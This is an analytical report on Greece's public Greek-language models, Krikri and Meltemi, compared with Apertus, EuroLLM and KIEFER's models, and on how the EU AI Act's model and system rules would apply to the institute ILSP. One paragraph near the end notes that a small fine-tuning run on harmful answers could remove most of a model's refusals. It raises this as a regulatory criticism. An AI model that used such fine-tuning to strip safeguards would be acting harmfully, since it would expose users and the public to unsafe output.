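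Greece has responded to the dependence problem with Pharos, one of the first seven EU "AI Factories", centres that give companies and researchers access to computing and expertise. The EU's supercomputing programme and the Greek government jointly fund it, and ILSP leads its work on Greek language models. Pharos arranges access to Daedalus, an 85.69-petaflop Greek supercomputer, according to E-Radio.gr's *Η ελληνική ΑΙ που φιλοδοξεί να μάθει αργκό* (2026). The same article describes Pharos as a base for Greek models, not a finished chatbot. Euro2day's *Τα 35 χρόνια του ΙΕΛ και η επόμενη ημέρα στην έρευνα* (2026) reports that ILSP is preparing a new model under Pharos.

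Daedalus could probably train a model like Llama 3.1-8B from scratch in a few weeks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1-8B, with about 15 trillion tokens, needed around 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At its rated speed of about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, Daedalus would need about 97 days. The actual time would probably be shorter because supercomputer ratings normally refer to high-precision arithmetic, and the same chips do the lower-precision arithmetic of AI training several times faster.

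If Greece used Daedalus for nothing else for a few weeks, it could train a model like Llama 3.1-8B from scratch, without Meta or Amazon. Meta's largest model from the same 2024 family has 405 billion parameters and would take about 50 times as long. Daedalus could therefore make Greece independent only for small models, and only if ILSP does not start from a company's model again.

Switzerland already has a publicly built model, Apertus, which two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using a public supercomputer, and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore investigate what Apertus learned and where it learned it, which nobody can fully do for Krikri. By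 a rough estimate, the larger version took almost nine times as much computing as Llama 3.1-8B, and it is still well behind the best company models.

Sharing the work across Europe may suit a country of Greece's size better than building its own models. EuroLLM, which a group of European universities and companies trained from scratch with EU support, covers all the EU's official languages. The chat version of its 22-billion-parameter model scores 72.2% on GreekMMLU, almost six points more than Krikri's chat version. ILSP supplies Greek data and tests to a similar effort, LLMs4EU, which adapts European multilingual models. If such models keep improving, ILSP may do more for Greek by supplying data than by building another model.

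### A private alternative

KIEFER released an open-weight Greek model with 27 billion parameters in July 2026, and Naftemporiki presented it as a new foundation for Greek-language AI in business, research and the public sector. The company offers much the same benefits as ILSP, including local use and less dependence on outside platforms. But KIEFER's *Sophea-Titan-1-FP8* states that the model is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, so the company is no more independent than ILSP.

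KIEFER's training raised the GreekMMLU score from 79.5% to 83.4%, a smaller gain than ILSP's training gave Llama, which rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. This suggests there is less Greek knowledge left to add as base models improve. Specialised training still seems to help with grammar, since KIEFER's Sophea-Genesis-1 produces the right word form 90% of the time, compared with 72% for Qwen3.6.

A better private model with free weights weakens the case for a public one but does not remove it. KIEFER keeps its training data and recipe secret. Its general model is 54 gigabytes, or 29 compressed, which is too large for most home graphics cards. ILSP also does work with little commercial appeal, such as recording Greek dialects and minority languages in the field and building speech recognition for them. But public work is easy to overlook. In 2026, two years after Meltemi's release, Proto Thema's *KIEFER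 AI Open Hackathon 2026* called an earlier KIEFER model "Greece's First Open-Source Large Language Model".

### Power over AI

Supporters of public models often make the larger claim that such models reduce the concentration of power over AI. Tse and colleagues list this among the benefits of open weights, which lower barriers to entry and give more people a say in how AI develops. Greece now has a team that has trained two language models and can check a supplier's claims, test foreign systems in Greek and advise ministries on what to buy. A ministry with a usable local model can also bargain somewhat better with OpenAI or Google.

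Sceptics can reply that the gravest risks come from the most advanced systems of the frontier companies, whose plans do not depend on whether Greece has an 8-billion-parameter model. Adapting Llama may even extend Meta's influence. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications built on a few base models share those models' flaws and can fail together.

The sceptics seem right about frontier risk. Krikri does not slow the leading companies or make their systems safer, and neither would a Greek model the size of Apertus. But Greece has gained expertise, and it could use some of that to test the companies' models. ILSP is already helping to set up a European centre for evaluating language technologies. If that centre took on safety testing, it would probably give Greece more influence over frontier AI than another national model would.

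## What the EU AI Act asks of an institute that adapts a model

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that people build on models, such as a chatbot or a ministry's software. ILSP probably has no duties under the model rules, because it used far too little computing power to count as the "provider" of a new model. This is an estimate based on non-binding guidance. The rules on systems matter more for safety.

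The Act is vague on when an adapted model counts as new, so the practical tests come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The "Digital Omnibus", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed several rules on AI systems but left the model definitions and the duties of model providers unchanged.

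### The main definitions

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that don't meet these criteria still count, and some that do are excluded, such as a model that only transcribes speech, however much computing went into it. Llama 3.1-8B, at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, exceeds the training threshold.

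Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the total for Llama 3.1-8B. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk, but it has no obvious reason to pick Krikri.

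A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. The definition includes public authorities, so being public does not exempt ILSP. Uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face normally counts as placing it on the market.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the adapter does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², takes its place. (For originals with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.)

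The guidelines accept the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. For the Greek models it gives:

| | Krikri 8B | Meltemi 7B (v1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.2 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Tokens used in the adaptation | 119 billion | 112 billion |
| Computing for the adaptation | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| Computing for the original model | about 7.2 × 10²³ | unknown |
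| Line for becoming a provider | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Adaptation as a share of that line | 2.4% | 15% |

The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a long passage. ILSP trained Krikri on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, so the real figure may be three times the estimate, or nearly 2 × 10²². The hardware sets an upper limit. The guidelines list an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second, and the H200 is no faster at this kind of arithmetic. Krikri's 16 chips, running at full speed for 50 days, could have performed at most 6.8 × 10²² operations, less than a third of the threshold. Meltemi's eight chips could have performed at most 1.2 × 10²² in 17 days, about a third of its threshold.

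The computing figures for the original models are less certain, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Estimating Llama's training computing from Meta's chip-hours instead gives a higher total, which puts Krikri even further below the one-third threshold. For Meltemi the fallback applies because Mistral has published nothing about its training data. Meltemi would pass a third of Mistral 7B's computing only if Mistral 7B was trained on fewer than about 350 billion tokens, and developers in 2023 typically used trillions.

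Meltemi would have been a closer case under an earlier draft. The Commission's consultation paper proposed a threshold of about 10²² for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A third of that is 3.3 × 10²¹, which Meltemi exceeds. The European Commission explains that it raised the threshold because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its smaller examples only for research, and it considered these unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

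ILSP could still have a provider's obligations under the Act, because the compute threshold is only an indication of significant change. Krikri's chat version writes far better Greek than Llama's, and a Greek user might well call that a significant change in capabilities. The best counterargument is that the model's other capabilities changed much less, as its English scores show.

With the same base model, ILSP would need about 5 trillion tokens to pass the one-third threshold, roughly forty times what it used, and there may not be that much usable Greek text. If ILSP instead used the Daedalus supercomputer to train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-8B from scratch, the training compute would exceed 10²³ FLOP and ILSP would be the provider without any one-third test. ILSP would then be independent of Meta but would have the full set of model duties. If ILSP built the model with partners,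 the consortium's coordinator would usually be the provider.

### What ILSP would owe as a provider

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. Two of them fall away for open-source models without systemic risk:

| Duty | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
| Inform companies that build systems on the model | Yes |
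| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

For an institute that adapts a model, all four obligations cover only the modification. ILSP would have to describe its Greek corpus but not the trillions of tokens used to train Llama. ILSP's papers already provide much of this information, including the main sources and the share of each language.

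Complying with the copyright rules would take more work. EU law lets rights holders opt out of automated text mining, and a provider must identify and respect these opt-outs. Roussis and colleagues say they used public, licensed or open-access datasets and complied with each dataset's policies. That does not show whether anyone checked for opt-outs by the individual websites in a large crawl.

None of the four duties requires a provider to test whether its model refuses harmful requests in Greek. The technical documentation must include evaluation results, but the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks only for models with systemic risk.

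The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which would cover Meltemi and the first Krikri. The European Commission treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model, so Krikri 1.5 would probably get the same deadline. The Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models, and if they can no longer reconstruct the training data, they may disclose and justify the gap. A new general-purpose model under Pharos would have to comply from its release.

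Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ILSP's annual income is about €6.4 million, less than half of the €15 million figure. The Commission promises a proportionate approach, so a fine near the maximum is very unlikely, but a small institute's lawyers would still consider the risk.

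### Why the licence matters

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence may require users to credit the author and may contain proportionate restrictions for safety.

Meltemi's Apache 2.0 licence appears to meet these conditions. Krikri's Llama 3.1 Community License probably does not, because it requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out to request a separate licence from Meta. The guidelines list such user thresholds among the restrictions that disqualify a licence, so the clause matters even though no Greek company is near that size.

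ILSP cannot remove the clause, because Meta's terms also bind anyone who distributes an adapted version. ILSP's annual report is therefore probably wrong, by the Act's standard, to call Krikri's licence "permissive open-source". If ILSP were a provider, it would have two duties for Meltemi and all four for Krikri. It could avoid the problem next time by starting from a base model under Apache 2.0.

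### Research and commercial activity

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exempts ILSP's experiments and failed runs, but the exemption ends when ILSP uploads a model for the public. The Act separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but Krikri hardly qualifies, since ILSP wants businesses and public bodies to use it.

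The definition of supply gives ILSP a better argument. Releasing a model counts as supplying it on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the model is free. A public institute that gives away the result of a research project could argue that it is not engaged in commerce, and the Commission's reason for raising the threshold lends some support to this view. But companies can build products on Krikri, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so ILSP would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

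### Chatbots and ministries

The rules on systems apply to ILSP's public chat service, chat.ilsp.gr, whether or not ILSP is a model provider. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images and sound. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add them. Anyone who downloads Krikri can run it without the marks, so the duty helps most with text from the official service.

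ILSP's status as a model provider affects who supervises the chat service. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If ILSP counts as having only adapted Krikri's underlying model, a Greek authority probably supervises the service. National supervision has started slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their contact points.

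The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes among these exam-scoring software and some systems that decide who gets essential public services. A Krikri assistant that explains algebra to a pupil is probably not high-risk, but one that marks the pupil's university entrance exam would be. A Krikri system that ranks benefit applicants for a ministry could also be high-risk.

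Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks and show that the systems are accurate and robust, which for a Greek public service should mean testing in Greek. The Digital Omnibus delayed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry could therefore run a system untested in Greek for several years without breaking these particular rules.

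ILSP may have obligations even though it only supplies the model. The company or ministry responsible for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its model supplier on the information and technical help it needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If Krikri counts as a general-purpose model, ILSP could have to explain its known weaknesses to a ministry, and the lack of any published safety score would become a practical problem.

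### What the compute test misses

The main weakness of the one-third test is that very little computation can change a model's safety behaviour. Someone who trained Llama 3.1-8B on 10 million tokens of harmful answers would use about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, one 500,000th of the amount that would make them a provider. That could remove most of the model's refusals. The few safety examples that ILSP added to Krikri add almost nothing to the total computation, but they probably affect its refusals more than billions of tokens of Greek law do.

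The European Commission concedes that the amount of computing is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose the measure because developers can calculate it easily, and says it may change its approach. It expects few modifications to meet the one-third test for now. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model so that the rules would not discourage people from adapting small models.

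A test based on behaviour would be harder to apply, because every hobbyist or university group that adapted a model would have to run safety evaluations to learn whether the law covered them. Large companies could afford the evaluations, but a public institute that depends on competitive grants might stop releasing models. Criminals who strip out safeguards would ignore the requirement anyway.

This reply is convincing about the existing duties. If ILSP counted as a provider, it would have to write a copyright policy and do more paperwork, but it would not have to measure how often Krikri refuses. A narrower rule could require public bodies that release chat models to publish refusal rates in the main language they serve, before and after each major update. ILSP could do this with the AttaQ questions it already has, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train Krikri.
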